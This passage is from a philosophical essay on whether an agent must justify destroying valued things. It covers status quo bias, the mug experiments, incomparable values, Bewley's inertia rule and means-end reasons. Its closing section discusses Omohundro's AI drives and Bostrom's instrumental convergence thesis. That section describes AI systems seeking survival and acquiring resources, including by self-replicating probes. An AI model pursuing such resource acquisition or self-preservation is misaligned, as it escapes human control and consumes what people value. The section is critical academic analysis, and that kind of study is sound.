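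If outcomes are described without including what was destroyed to reach them, an agent that is still reluctant to replace things gets odd results. Suppose it can own one of three woods, A, B or C, worth 100, 106 and 112, and replaces the one it has only for a gain of at least 10.

If the agent starts with A and someone offers it C, it accepts, because the gain is 12. If it starts with B, it refuses C, because the gain is only 6. So an agent that starts with B, which is better than A, ends up with a worse wood than an agent that starts with A.

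Still, this agent is safe from the money pump described earlier, in which an agent pays to get back to where it began. Every exchange it accepts raises the value of what it owns by at least 10, so it can never return to something it has given up. If all the woods remain on offer, it also ends up less than 10 short of the best, because it stops only when none of them is worth at least 10 more than its own.

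The order of the offers can also matter. Suppose B is worth 111 and C is worth 120. If the agent starts with A and is offered B, it accepts for a gain of 11, then refuses C because the further gain is only 9. If it had turned down B, it would have taken C. A dealer who knew the agent's rule and wanted to keep C could exploit this by offering B first. An agent that saw both offers coming would do better to wait for C.

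Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, explains that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe such choices by giving a person a separate ranking for each starting point. With the original figures, the agent ranks the woods C, A, B when it owns A and ranks them B, C, A when it owns B. Neither ranking contains a contradiction, and the agent never holds both at once.

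The odd result disappears if the loss of the old wood counts as part of the outcome. Suppose losing a wood is itself as bad as losing 10 units of value:

| Starting wood | Worth if kept | Worth if exchanged for C | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 112 − 10 = 102 | 102 |
| B | 106 | 112 − 10 = 102 | 106 |

The agent now makes the same choices as before, but the better start leads to the better total. It has become an ordinary maximiser that counts the destruction of a wood as bad.

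A critic may object that redescribing the outcomes can make almost any behaviour look rational. Frederic Schick, in *Status Quo Basing and the Logic of Value* (1999), asks whether it is irrational to value things as gains or losses from one's present position. According to Nebel, Schick holds that what people value depends on how they see an outcome, so getting a mug might be a different outcome for someone who already has candy. Nebel objects that this would excuse almost every effect of wording on people's choices.

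Bostrom and Ord describe a well-known example of such an effect. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When they described one programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72 per cent chose it over a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. When they told another group that 400 people would die under the same programme, only 22 per cent chose it. The two descriptions refer to the same outcome, so people have no reason to rank them differently. Keeping B and exchanging it for C, by contrast, lead to different outcomes. But the agent still has to explain why losing B matters apart from the value it has already counted.

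Nebel suggests that an outcome may be better partly because someone in it acted rightly, so the rightness of preserving B could count in its favour. Consequentialists cannot say this, because they already explain an act's rightness by the value of its outcome. They would need to point to something else that is bad about the loss, such as grief, disrespect or harm to the wood itself.

Whether it is irrational to let the starting point matter also depends on what the agent starts with. If A, B and C were sums of money, refusing to exchange £106 for £112 would waste £6. In the Book of Job, God allows Satan to destroy Job's family and wealth, then gives him ten more children and twice as many animals. Nebel says Job had reason to prefer that his original family survive and to regret its replacement. If Job had started with the later children, he would have had just as much reason to keep them.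 When people love particular family members, the family they have most reason to want depends on the one they already have.

Love takes time to develop, however, whereas the agent's margin of 10 applies as soon as it acquires a wood. If the margin represents attachment, it should start close to zero and grow as the wood becomes familiar. An owner who has lived beside B for thirty years might then reasonably refuse C, but one who bought B yesterday should probably take it.

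People can also become content with bad situations because they see no way out. Amartya Sen's examples include a "dominated housewife" whose preferences adapt to her position. Some philosophers therefore distrust preferences that depend on the status quo. Nebel replies that preferring one's own domination is irrational because domination is so bad. A defender of the margin can similarly restrict it to things worth keeping.

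### The charge of status quo bias

*Against Conservatism About Value*, a Substack essay, argues that Cohen's principle turns an irrational desire to keep things as they are into a theory of value. If so, the principle appeals to people because of a defect in their thinking, and its appeal is poor evidence that it is true.

Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. Under their reversal test, anyone who opposes both raising and lowering a quantity must defend the present amount. Their main example is human intelligence, which many people think it would be bad to raise or lower.

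Nebel uses "status quo bias" more neutrally, for any tendency to prefer a state of affairs because it is the status quo. He agrees that Cohen's view supports this tendency but argues that the tendency is sometimes fully rational. Someone who opposes both changes to human intelligence can use Cohen's principle to answer Bostrom and Ord, by arguing that either change might damage existing ways of life worth preserving. Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, since the benefits of greater intelligence might still outweigh the loss.

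Cohen thinks the status quo deserves protection only where changing it would destroy something valuable. Suppose a genie offers to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road, without accidents, expense or any other drawback. Few would think that people now driving on the left is a reason to refuse.

Bostrom and Ord also propose a "double reversal" test. Suppose a chemical in the water supply is about to cause mild brain damage, and a safe gene therapy can raise everyone's intelligence by just enough to offset it. Surely people should take the therapy. Years later the chemical disappears, and everyone will gradually become more intelligent than they were before the chemical appeared. It would be absurd to poison the water to prevent this. If it is good to let intelligence rise in that case, Bostrom and Ord argue, it would have been good to raise it in the first place.

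This is a stronger challenge to anyone who says that the present level of intelligence is worth preserving for its own sake than to someone who wants to keep a particular wood. If a fungus were about to kill the old trees and make room for slightly finer ones, Cohen's conservative would pay to treat the fungus. This person wants to save the same trees whether nature or the forester threatens them. A critic may still think the preference mistaken, but has not shown it to be inconsistent.

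The proposal in *Warrants to conserve* would avoid status quo bias altogether, because an owner who keeps the oaks for their age is not keeping them because they are already there. Unlike Cohen's reason, however, this one does not apply to every valuable thing that exists.

### Mugs and chocolate

The best-known evidence that people favour what they have comes from the economist Jack Knetsch. Economists normally assume that a person who is just willing to trade one good for another would also be willing to trade back. Knetsch challenged that assumption in *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves* (1989). His experiment, as Coglode's *Ownership Bias* describes it, involved 218 people in three groups. One group received coffee mugs and another received chocolate bars, and people in both groups could swap their gift for the other. People in the third group chose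 between a mug and a chocolate bar.

According to Bostrom and Ord, participants received either a mug or chocolate after filling out a short questionnaire and could swap their gift by raising a card marked "Trade". About 90 per cent kept what they had. Since the experimenters assigned the gifts at random, about half the recipients should have got the one they liked less. For example, if 60 per cent of people prefer mugs and the two groups are the same size, 60 per cent of the mug group and 40 per cent of the chocolate group should keep their gifts, which averages 50 per cent. The average is the same whatever share prefers mugs. If half the recipients would have preferred the other gift and only a tenth of all recipients traded, about four-fifths of those who got the gift they liked less kept it.

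Economists still disagree about why this happens. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler reported that the effect disappears when experimenters change certain procedures, which led researchers to question whether it comes from people's preferences. Experiments outside the laboratory have had mixed results. In *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, Heffetz and List (2011) tested the theory that people measure gains and losses from what they expect to own. They treated a mug and a pen alike except for the probability that a participant would end up owning each. They found no evidence that expectations alone could reproduce any of Knetsch's effect. This counts against that explanation but doesn't show that the effect is unreal.

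The experiment also does not show that the participants made a mistake. Bostrom and Ord concede that people may have quickly become emotionally attached to their gifts, in which case keeping them could be rational. They think attachment is a less likely explanation for the results of a survey of Californian electricity customers, who chose among six combinations of price and reliability. One group already had very reliable service, and the other had cheaper, less reliable service. In the first group, 60.2 per cent chose to keep their service and only 5.7 per cent chose the other group's. In the second group, 58.3 per cent chose to keep their service and 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable one. But customers were not randomly assigned to their service, and households may have adapted to the service they had.

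Even if both studies revealed errors, mugs and electricity contracts are not plausible examples of the valuable things Cohen wanted to preserve. Nebel makes a similar point about Coca-Cola, which replaced its original formula in 1985 with a sweeter one that had done much better in blind tastings. Customers objected, and the company brought the old formula back. Nebel doubts that the original drink was valuable for its own sake, so he does not need to say the customers were right.

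The experiments do weaken one argument for conservatism. If people cling to chocolate bars they received a few minutes ago, they would probably want to keep an old statue even if there were no special reason to preserve it, so the fact that most people want to keep it is weak evidence that such a reason exists. But the experiments do not show that there is no such reason, because people would also want to keep the statue if there were one. Sass's explanation in terms of respect and Nebel's in terms of what is good for a thing do not depend on how many people share the intuition, and one has to judge them on their merits.

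*Wisdom of the Established Pattern* (2023) takes a more favourable view of the bias, suggesting that such inclinations probably have some lasting adaptive value. But as Bostrom and Ord point out in another context, evolution selects for whatever spreads genes, which may not be what makes lives go well. They also note that people tend to overestimate how long their emotional reactions will last. An owner who keeps the wood to avoid grieving for it should consider that the grief may pass sooner than expected.

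Nebel himself warns that people may give the conservative principle too much weight and use it to rationalise preferences they already had. He thinks the danger is greatest where the status quo contains injustice, as in Cohen's example of ancient Egypt, which had both slavery and the pyramids. He thinks ending the injustice usually matters more in such cases than preserving the valuable things, though people may still have reason to regret losing them.

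## When the values at stake cannot be compared

Tversky and Kahneman explain people's reluctance to trade by giving each person a separate ranking of options for each starting point. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that this treats one person with different possessions as several agents, so nobody can judge whether a decision leaves the person better or worse off. Mandler proposes instead that the person's preferences stay the same but are incomplete. An owner may refuse to exchange a wood for an observatory because the owner ranks neither above the other.

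### Small improvements

Two options are incomparable if neither is better and they are not exactly equal in value. Philosophers also use "incommensurable", but in more than one sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, some apply it to things that people can rank but not measure, as when oatmeal is a better breakfast than cereal but nobody can say how much better. Others, including Raz, reserve it for pairs that nobody can rank. Only incommensurability in this second sense conflicts with completeness, the first of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.

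The usual evidence that some values cannot be compared is the small-improvement argument, which Raz and several others used in the 1980s. Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity*, asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Each seems better in some respects and neither seems better overall. The blog post *Parity of Value* (2007) explains why it doesn't follow that they were equally creative. If they were exactly equal, then Mozart+, an imagined composer slightly more creative than Mozart, would have to be more creative than Michelangelo. Most people who could not rank the original pair will not think that such a small improvement puts Mozart+ ahead of Michelangelo, so they should not call the original pair equal.

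The woodland's owner can run the same test. If it finds neither the wood nor the observatory better, it can ask whether adding one oak would make the wood better than the observatory, as it would if the choice were between two equally good woods.

Chang thinks Mozart and Michelangelo are "on a par" rather than incomparable. Being on a par is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. The difference matters little to an owner deciding whether to fell trees, because either way neither option is best and tossing a coin seems the wrong way to choose. Both relations count as incomparability in the sense defined above.

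An agent with many terminal values is the most likely to face this problem. Suppose it scores options on each value but has no rates of exchange between values, so it can rank two options only when one is better on every value. If the scores are random and independent, this happens half the time with two values, but only once in 512 comparisons with ten. Real scores are often correlated, which makes it more common. An agent with a fixed rate between every pair of values can compare all its options however many values it has, but each added value is one more for which it may lack a rate.

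### Whether incomparable goods refute consequentialism

Sophie Grace Chappell argues in *The Implications of Incommensurability* (2001) that consequentialism is false if goods are incommensurable. In outline, the argument is that consequentialism tells people to bring about the best available outcome, which exists only if outcomes have an overall ranking. If knowledge and living nature are basic goods with no common measure, an outcome with more knowledge cannot be ranked against one with more nature, so nobody can do what consequentialism requires.

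The argument depends on cases in which no ranking of the options exists, such as those that pass the small-improvement test. A plurality of goods is not enough, because consequentialists can accept several fundamental goods, as *Justificatory Moral Pluralism* (Campos and Vaz, 2021) points out. The lack of a common measure is not enough either. *Moral Pluralism and the Environment* (Brennan, 1992) quotes Bernard Williams, who calls "utterly baseless" the assumption that people cannot rationally weigh two considerations without a third in terms of which to compare them. If he is right, an owner might correctly judge an observatory better than a wood without measuring both on a common scale.

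Even in those cases, the effect on consequentialism depends on how one states it. If the wood and the observatory are incomparable, neither has more valuable consequences, so on Vallentyne's definition the owner may choose either. That version of the theory remains tenable, though it gives less guidance. The maximiser of the earlier sections cannot treat the options as incomparable, because it gives each a single expected total, and two totals are either equal or one is larger.

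Chappell's argument is also a problem for some of consequentialism's rivals. Ross tells people to follow the weightiest of their conflicting duties, but if the weights of two duties can't be compared, neither is the weightiest. On the default reading, an owner needs a better reason to fell a tree than to keep it, and the owner may be unable to tell whether they have one.

A further problem for the permissive version of consequentialism is that a series of permissible choices can leave an agent with less of everything it values.

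### More than one utility function

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions give an agent a single utility function. In *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok show that if preferences may be incomplete but satisfy the other standard conditions, a set of utility functions represents them. The agent ranks one option at least as high as another only if its expected utility is at least as high on every function in the set. When the functions rank two options in opposite orders, the agent has no preference between them.

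Each function can represent one answer to how much a wood is worth. Suppose the agent's values imply only that a unit of wood is worth between 1 and 3 units of knowledge. The hill has three possible states. In Keep, the agent leaves the wood alone, with a small weather station in a clearing. In Convert, telescopes replace part of the wood. In Spoilt, the agent has later removed the telescopes and replanted the trees, but the trees grow back slightly poorer and the weather station is never rebuilt to its old standard.

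| | Wood | Knowledge | Total if wood counts once | Total if wood counts three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 10 | 2 | 12 | 32 |
| Convert | 6 | 9 | 15 | 27 |
| Spoilt | 9 | 1 | 10 | 28 |

Keep is better than Convert on one total and worse on the other, and the same is true of Convert and Spoilt. An agent that moves freely between incomparable options can therefore go from Keep to Convert and then to Spoilt without choosing something worse than what it has at either step, even though Spoilt is worse than Keep on both wood and knowledge.

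No agent with a single rate of exchange between wood and knowledge would take both steps. Moving to Convert gains 7 units of knowledge and loses 4 of wood, which is an improvement only if a unit of wood is worth less than 1.75 units of knowledge. Moving on to Spoilt gains 3 units of wood and loses 8 of knowledge, which is an improvement only if a unit of wood is worth more than about 2.67 units of knowledge.

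### Leaving the default only for something better

The economist Truman Bewley proposed a rule that blocks the first step. *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley 2002, first circulated in 1986) builds on Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. Bewley's agent has a range of probabilities and prefers one gamble to another only if the first has a higher expected value under every probability in the range. Under his "inertia assumption", the agent stays with the status quo unless it prefers an alternative.

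This fills a gap in the earlier example of missing evidence. In that example, the wood was worth 9, the telescopes would yield 10 or nothing, and a maximiser would fell the wood only if the probability of success was above 0.9. If the agent knows only that the probability lies between 0.85 and 0.95, Bewley's rule requires it to keep the wood.

A generally cautious agent would behave differently from Bewley's. Bewley contrasts his theory with that of Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, whose agents judge each gamble by its lowest expected value. On the same figures, the untested telescopes have an expected value between 8.5 and 9.5, so a Gilboa–Schmeidler agent prefers the wood, whichever it starts with. Bewley's agent would keep the telescopes if it already had them, because their expected value might be higher than the wood's 9.

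The rule works the same way for a range of utility functions. An agent that starts with Keep refuses Convert because wood might count three times, so it never reaches the point where it would accept Spoilt. Any option it does accept becomes its new default. Each move is therefore an improvement on every function, and a series of moves cannot leave the agent with something worse than it started with.

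Under this rule, the agent must justify destroying what it has. It will give up 4 units of wood only for more than 12 units of knowledge, so that felling is an improvement even if each unit of wood is worth three of knowledge. To get the same 4 units back, it would give up fewer than 4 units of knowledge. Cohen declined to say how large his bias in favour of existing things should be. Here the range of exchange rates determines the margin, without an added bonus for existing. An agent with a single exchange rate would have no margin.

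But the range must have an upper limit. If one of the agent's utility functions counted only wood, felling would always be worse on that function, and no amount of knowledge could justify felling. The rule would then be the absolute prohibition that Fox rejected.

### Whether rationality requires the rule

Bewley treats inertia, or sticking to a default, as an extra assumption that is consistent with rationality, but he writes that "inertia is not a consequence of rationality." Mandler, in *Economics without Preferences*, describes refusing any exchange one cannot judge as the simplest way to avoid manipulation, so there may be other ways.

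The agent could instead remember what it has given up. It could move from Keep to Convert and then refuse Spoilt because Spoilt is worse than the wood it once had. It could also choose a whole plan in advance. Bewley notes that an agent that foresees a sequence of offers, and follows a plan that no other available plan beats, cannot become a money pump, even if some of its choices look intransitive. Both methods keep the agent from ending up with Spoilt, but they still allow it to fell the trees and stop at Convert.

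So incomplete preferences do not by themselves oblige the agent to justify felling the wood. They give it a reason to avoid ending up in a state that is worse in every respect, and the rule is one way of doing that. Anyone who wants special protection for the wood must explain why the agent should adopt this rule rather than one of the others.

An agent that follows the rule one step at a time can also end up with a worse result than it needs to. A comment on the LessWrong essay *Why Not Subagents* makes this objection to John Wentworth's proposal that agents should trade only for what they strictly prefer. Suppose there is a fourth state, Improved, with 11 units of wood and 3 of knowledge, which the agent can reach only through Convert. Perhaps income from the telescopes would pay for a better wood and a better weather station. Improved is better than Keep on both values, but an agent that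 refuses Convert will never reach it.

An agent that knew about both offers could solve this by applying the rule to whole plans. The plan that ends with Improved is better than Keep on every function, so the agent adopts it. The plan that ends with Spoilt is worse, and the plan that stops at Convert is incomparable, so the agent rejects both. The agent cannot plan this way when offers come as a surprise, as they do in Bewley's first version of inertia.

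### What the rule protects

Masatlioglu and Ok (2013), in *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments*, describe a similar rule in terms of criteria. They assume that a person chooses consistently among problems with the same default, and that a default so bad that any alternative would beat it has no influence. They also assume that an option the person would choose over the default would be the only choice if it were itself the default. For a finite set of options, they prove that anyone who meets these conditions acts as if scoring every option on several criteria and choosing the one with the highest total. If there is a default, the person first discards every option that scores lower than the default on any criterion.

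If the criteria are wood and knowledge, this person would choose Convert when starting with none of the three states, because its sum of 15 is the highest, but would stay with Keep when starting there. The person has a rate of exchange and uses it whenever there is no default, so the values are not incomparable. Masatlioglu and Ok describe their model as one of "bounded rationality". An owner who refuses Convert may therefore have a gap in its preferences or may be holding back from something it would otherwise prefer, and we cannot tell which from the refusal alone.

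The rule can also make the agent give up a lot, because it refuses any trade that scores worse on even one function, however small the loss. Suppose someone offers it 11 units of knowledge for 4 of wood. The trade gains 7 on the function that counts wood once and loses 1 on the function that counts it three times, so the agent refuses. If it refuses ten such offers for ten different plots, it gives up 70 units on the first function to avoid losing 10 on the second. Masatlioglu and Ok's most extreme example is a person who never leaves the default, no matter how good the alternatives are.

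If an agent cannot trade its terminal values off against each other, each additional value can be another reason to reject a change. Suppose it has ten independent values, and a random alternative is equally likely to be better or worse than the default on each. The alternative will be better on all ten only once in 1,024 cases. An agent that required this would rarely cut down a wood, but it would also rarely depart from the default in any other way.

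Masatlioglu and Ok also describe a milder version, in which the agent tolerates losing up to a fixed amount of each good. If the agent tolerates losing 4 units of wood, it can move to Convert, since that also has the higher sum. But the limit resets with each new default. An agent that tolerates losing 1 unit of wood at a time, and gains 2 units of knowledge with each step, will clear all 10 units of wood in ten steps. The strict rule prevents this because an option that beats a later default on every criterion must also beat the earlier one.

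With diminishing returns, even the strict rule may not protect the whole wood. An agent with the function √w + 2√k keeps 20 of the wood's 100 hectares, and one with 2√w + 2√k keeps 50. If an agent has both functions and considers one hectare at a time, felling increases both until 50 hectares are left, after which it lowers the second. If the agent starts with a hill covered in observatories and can convert the land back without loss, replanting increases both functions until there are 20 hectares of wood. Any amount of wood between 20 and 50 hectares stays as it is, because changing it in either direction would lower one of the functions.

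So the rule favours whichever option is the default. An owner that starts with Convert would refuse to restore Keep, because if wood counts only once, the total would fall from 15 to 12. If a previous owner had cleared the wood illegally, the rule would protect the cleared land just as it had protected the trees. It also gives no reason to regret the clearing, since Keep and Convert were incomparable all along.

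The present state of the hill need not even be the default. In Bewley's account, the agent compares new options with what it had already planned to do. If it had planned to build the telescopes before it learned to care about trees, felling the wood would be the default, and the wood's defenders would have to show that keeping it was better on every one of the agent's utility functions. If a fungus is killing the oaks, the default could be keeping the wood, which means treating the trees, or doing nothing, which means letting them die. The agent's utility functions do not settle which of these should be the default. Cohen, Nebel and Rolston each give reasons that might settle it. Those reasons concern the value of existing things or the difference between causing and allowing a loss, and would matter even to an agent with complete preferences.

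### Ignorance and vagueness

A critic may say that, of any two options, either one is better or they are exactly equal, and the agent does not know which. The small-improvement argument does not rule this out. Someone who can't tell which of two jars holds more coins still won't be able to tell after adding one coin to the first jar, even though the two numbers are comparable.

If incomparability is only ignorance, the agent can treat the value of wood as another uncertain quantity. With knowledge as the fixed unit, and wood equally likely to be worth 1 or 3, the average is 2. Keep then has an expected total of 22 and Convert 21, so the agent should keep the wood. If a value of 1 is three times as likely as 3, the average is 1.5, and the totals are 17 for Keep and 18 for Convert, so the agent should convert it. The agent weighs the probabilities and gives no special protection to what it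 already has. But this calculation needs definite odds. Without them, the agent has only Bewley's range of probabilities and again needs some rule for choosing.

Another possible explanation is that "better" is vague. Like "bald", it may have no sharp boundary, so that in some cases it is neither clearly true nor clearly false that the observatory is better. *The small improvement argument* (2008) claims that the argument does not distinguish incomparability from this sort of indeterminacy. Chang agrees that it cannot do so alone, but offers a separate reply. People can settle whether a borderline bald man is bald by arbitrarily deciding to call him bald, and there is nothing further to find out. If they arbitrarily declare Mozart more creative than Michelangelo, she thinks the substantive question of how the two compare is still open.

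Her case for parity starts with Talentlessi, a very bad composer who is plainly less creative than Michelangelo. She imagines improving him by small steps until he is as good as Mozart. If such a small step can never turn two comparable things into incomparable ones, Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. Since neither is better than the other and they are not equally good, there must be a fourth relation, parity. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument exploits the vagueness of "is comparable with". The same reasoning would imply that a single grain is a heap, because removing one grain never turns a heap into something else.

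Vagueness changes the agent's practical position less than ignorance does. Each precise way of drawing the boundary corresponds to one utility function, and Convert is clearly better only if it is better on all of them. The agent could still keep its default until something clearly better came along, or it could pick a precise rate within the range and stick to it. Both policies would keep it away from Spoilt equally well. At a rate of 2 it would keep the wood, and at 1.5 it would fell part of it. Chang's reply gives some reason to find picking a rate unsatisfying, since an owner who fells a wood at an arbitrary rate has not answered whether felling it was better.

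### Asking people to price nature

Economists who want to include nature in a cost-benefit analysis sometimes ask people how much they would pay to protect it. Brennan describes a study in which economists from the University of Wyoming showed people photographs of their surroundings with cleaner and dirtier air, and asked how much they would add to their electricity bills to keep visibility from falling from one level to the next. In another study, researchers asked hunters how much they would pay to maintain stocks of grizzly bears and bighorn sheep.

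Brennan reports the philosopher Mark Sagoff's criticism that many people refuse to co-operate with such surveys. Some will not name a price, while others make "protest bids" higher than they could afford. When asked how much compensation they would accept for a loss, some demand an infinite amount.

Sagoff concludes that these questions involve people's values as well as their preferences. Someone might bribe a judge to keep their driving licence, and later help to vote the same judge out of office for being corrupt. This person wants different things as a consumer and as a citizen, and a survey about electricity bills measures only what they want as a consumer. Brennan argues that people lack a single ordering of preferences even within one role. He cannot say whether he prefers Schumann's *Études Symphoniques* to Chopin's *Préludes*, but insists that he isn't indifferent. The small-improvement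 test could support him if he still couldn't say which he prefers when offered a slightly better recording of the Chopin.

Protest bids are weak evidence of incomparability. A person who refuses to name a price may be unable to compare clean air with money, or may think that the power company should pay, or may suspect that the survey will be used to excuse more pollution. A demand for infinite compensation, taken literally, counts against incomparability, because someone who would accept no sum of money for the loss of a view has ranked the view above every sum, and that is a comparison, even if an extreme one.

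Another finding fits incomplete preferences better. According to Mandler, people consistently say that a small worsening of the environment does far more harm than a small clean-up does good. An agent with a range of exchange rates would say the same. The woodland's owner would demand more than 3 units of knowledge for losing a unit of wood, but would give up less than 1 unit of knowledge to gain a unit of wood. But people who were merely biased towards what they had would also answer this way, as would the person in Masatlioglu and Ok's model. The gap is therefore evidence that people do not apply one exact rate in both directions, but it does not show whether they lack such a rate or have one and fail to follow it.

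Incomparability still matters for policy. Mandler points out that when people's valuations span a range, many different levels of environmental quality pass a cost-benefit test. Economists have often avoided the problem by using the smallest valuations people report, which biases their advice against public goods such as clean air. An adviser who did this for the woodland's owner would count wood only once and recommend Convert.

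## Whether usefulness for other ends can justify the loss

An agent that knows exactly how the value of trees compares with the value of knowledge must still show that destroying the trees would help to produce the knowledge. Suppose the agent wants to cast a large telescope mirror. The furnace has to burn for weeks, and the nearest fuel is a stand of old oaks that the agent values for their own sake. If asked why it burned them, the agent can answer that it needed the heat, but it wanted the heat only for the discoveries astronomers will make with the mirror.

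### How reasons pass from ends to means

Philosophers say that reasons "transmit" from ends to means. If the agent has reason to want the discoveries, and a mirror would help astronomers make them, it has reason to cast the mirror, and therefore to heat the furnace. Niko Kolodny defends a principle of this kind, on which the reason for a means depends on how strong the reason for the end is and how likely the means is to help bring it about. Since the justification for each earlier step comes from the discoveries, the agent has no reason to heat the furnace if they would be worth nothing or if the mirror is bound to crack as it cools.

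The agent therefore can't strengthen its case by counting each step toward an end as a separate reason. Maguire (2016), in *Extrinsic Value and the Separability of Reasons*, imagines a button that would give two dogs a treat each. Each dog's pleasure is a reason to press it, but the fact that two dogs would be pleased is not a third reason. He says reasons overlap when the same basic value explains them. So an agent that says the oaks would give it heat, a mirror and a discovery has given one reason. Distinct ends do add up. In another of Maguire's examples, someone who hates the mall has three errands there, none of which is worth the trip on its own, but the three together are. The furnace might likewise serve several ends, such as casting a mirror and heating a clinic next door.

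Not every end can help justify its means. Rippon (2011), in *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle*, notes that if merely intending an end gave people a reason to take the means, someone with no reason to drink a glass of petrol could acquire one by deciding to fill their stomach with any liquid. Rippon calls this the Bootstrapping Problem. Similarly, an owner could acquire a reason to fell the oaks by deciding that the hill should be bare.

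Raz's solution is that people have reason to take the means to an end only if they have undefeated reason to pursue that end. Christine Korsgaard also argues that an end gives people reason to take the means only if there is some independent reason to have that end. John Broome instead holds that rationality requires you either to take the means you believe necessary to an end you intend or to give up the end. On his view, an owner who intends to have a bare hill but never cuts down the trees is incoherent, and giving up the plan would resolve the incoherence just as well as cutting them down.

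Rippon defends Broome's approach because it explains why someone who pursues a pointless end efficiently seems more rational, in one way, than someone who pursues it badly. But coherence between means and ends doesn't justify anything by itself. The owner could be just as coherent by abandoning the plan as by felling the oaks, so to justify felling them, the owner has to say what is good about a bare hill.

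"It was useful" is therefore an incomplete justification until the agent names something it values for its own sake. It is then weighing one terminal value against another. Cohen's charge that the agent treats a valuable thing as a mere means doesn't automatically apply, since an agent that would have spared the oaks if it could have found coal did not treat them as mere firewood.

Maguire thinks some good results cannot justify the loss that produces them. In his main example, a sniper could shoot the footballer Pelé during a World Cup final, and millions would grieve. Grief at a tragedy is better than indifference, so each person's grief has some value. With enough mourners, the total would exceed the badness of the death. Maguire denies that this gives the sniper any reason to shoot. The grief is valuable only as a response to something bad, and the death together with one person's grief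 is worse than having neither. He argues that because no one person's grief provides a reason to shoot, everyone's grief together doesn't provide one either.

So the owner could not justify burning the oaks by appealing to the admirable grief of neighbours who mourn them. If the fire also led children nearby to improve their lives, Maguire would count that in its favour, because their lives would be better whatever had caused the improvement. To agree that the grief cannot help justify the fire, a maximiser would have to deny that grief adds value to the world, or again count the destruction itself as an evil.

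### The cheapest way to the same end

Suppose the mirror is worth 15 to the agent and the oaks are worth 10. Burning the oaks to make the mirror leaves the agent 5 better off than keeping them and having no mirror. But a merchant will sell the agent enough coal for the furnace for 3.

| Plan | Value of the mirror | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do without | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Burn the oaks | 15 | 10 | 5 |
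| Buy coal | 15 | 3 | 12 |

Burning the oaks is better than having no mirror, but that net gain alone does not justify burning them. The agent should buy the coal instead, because it could then have the same mirror and keep the oaks.

More generally, let V be the value of the end, L the loss from destroying the valued thing, and p the probability of achieving the end by destroying it. Another plan would achieve the end with probability q at a cost of c. By the agent's own values, destroying the thing is justified only if, for every other plan available,

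pV − L ≥ qV − c

One of those plans is to do nothing, which involves no loss. Comparing the fire with doing nothing shows whether burning the oaks makes the mirror more likely, and whether that extra chance of having the mirror is worth more than the oaks. Comparing the fire with buying coal shows whether the agent could pursue the mirror with less loss.

When two plans are equally likely to achieve an end, the value of that end doesn't affect the choice between them. Coal is better than oak by 7 whether the mirror is worth 15 or 15,000. So an agent that defends burning oak by saying how much astronomy matters hasn't explained why it didn't buy coal.

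The value of the end matters again if the coal might fail. With a mirror worth 15, coal is still the better choice if its chance of working is above 8 in 15, or about 53 per cent. If the mirror is worth 1,500, the chance has to be above 99.5 per cent. An agent that cares enormously about one end can therefore justify destroying almost anything else it values for a small gain in reliability.

The agent must count the loss of everything it values. If the coal lies under a meadow worth 12 to it, and mining would destroy the meadow, burning the oaks loses less value. The agent must also consider destroying less. If six of ten oaks would heat the furnace, burning the other four serves no end. Even Maguire's sniper has to consider whether dropping Pelé through a trapdoor and pretending he had been shot would make the crowd grieve.

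Philosophers disagree about whether a wasteful means has any justification. Raz holds that if you have an undefeated reason to do something, you have a reason to follow each plan that would achieve it, though not to follow more than one. Broome objects that you could avoid hunger this afternoon by eating a sandwich or by killing yourself, so on Raz's principle your reason to avoid hunger would also be a reason to kill yourself. Raz accepts this conclusion. Rippon agrees with Broome and thinks Raz has misunderstood what it means to have a reason to do one thing or another.

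On both views, the agent should buy coal, but they differ about whether it could justify burning the oaks anyway. On Raz's view, it could offer what Gardner calls a partial justification, since the fire did heat the furnace. On Broome's view, it may not have even a partial justification, because coal was available.

It is also not obvious what it means for an act to serve an end. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, a forthcoming article, argues that claims about what is useful for most goals need an account of what it is to promote a goal, and examines accounts based on probability. Any such account needs a baseline to compare the act with, and choosing one is difficult. Burning the oaks raises the chance of a mirror from 0 to 1 if the agent would otherwise leave the furnace cold, but does not raise it if the agent would otherwise buy coal. The inequality avoids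 this problem by comparing the fire with every alternative, so the agent cannot choose a convenient baseline.

An agent must meet at least these conditions to justify the loss. On the premium reading, even having no other fuel might not be enough, because the net gain of 5 might be smaller than the premium.

### Resources that serve almost any end

Coal would help the agent cast a mirror, heat a clinic or forge a plough. One might expect agents to want such widely useful things whatever their ends are. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have basic "drives", including one to acquire resources, unless their designers counteracted them.

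Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls a version of this idea the instrumental convergence thesis. Some things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes survival, better technology and resources. He argues that an agent with mature technology could use matter and energy for almost any purpose, and that self-replicating space probes would let it acquire more with very little effort. Even an agent that only wanted to make 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources so that it could repeatedly check that it had made 32.

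Bostrom adds that the paperclip maker would acquire the resources if doing so had "no relevant cost" to it and nothing else had higher expected utility. For an agent that values the raw material, using it up always has a relevant cost. Its goals may still give it a reason to burn the oaks for energy, but their value is a reason not to, and the thesis does not establish which reason is stronger. Most of Bostrom's examples concern agents that want only paperclips or the digits of pi, and so have no such reason against using up the material.

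If a thing can be used only once, its value as a resource is the value of its best use, however many uses it has. Suppose the oaks are worth more than 6 standing, and could serve any of ten ends, each worth 6. Burning them for one end leaves nothing for the other nine, so they are worth only 6 as fuel, and the agent should keep them.

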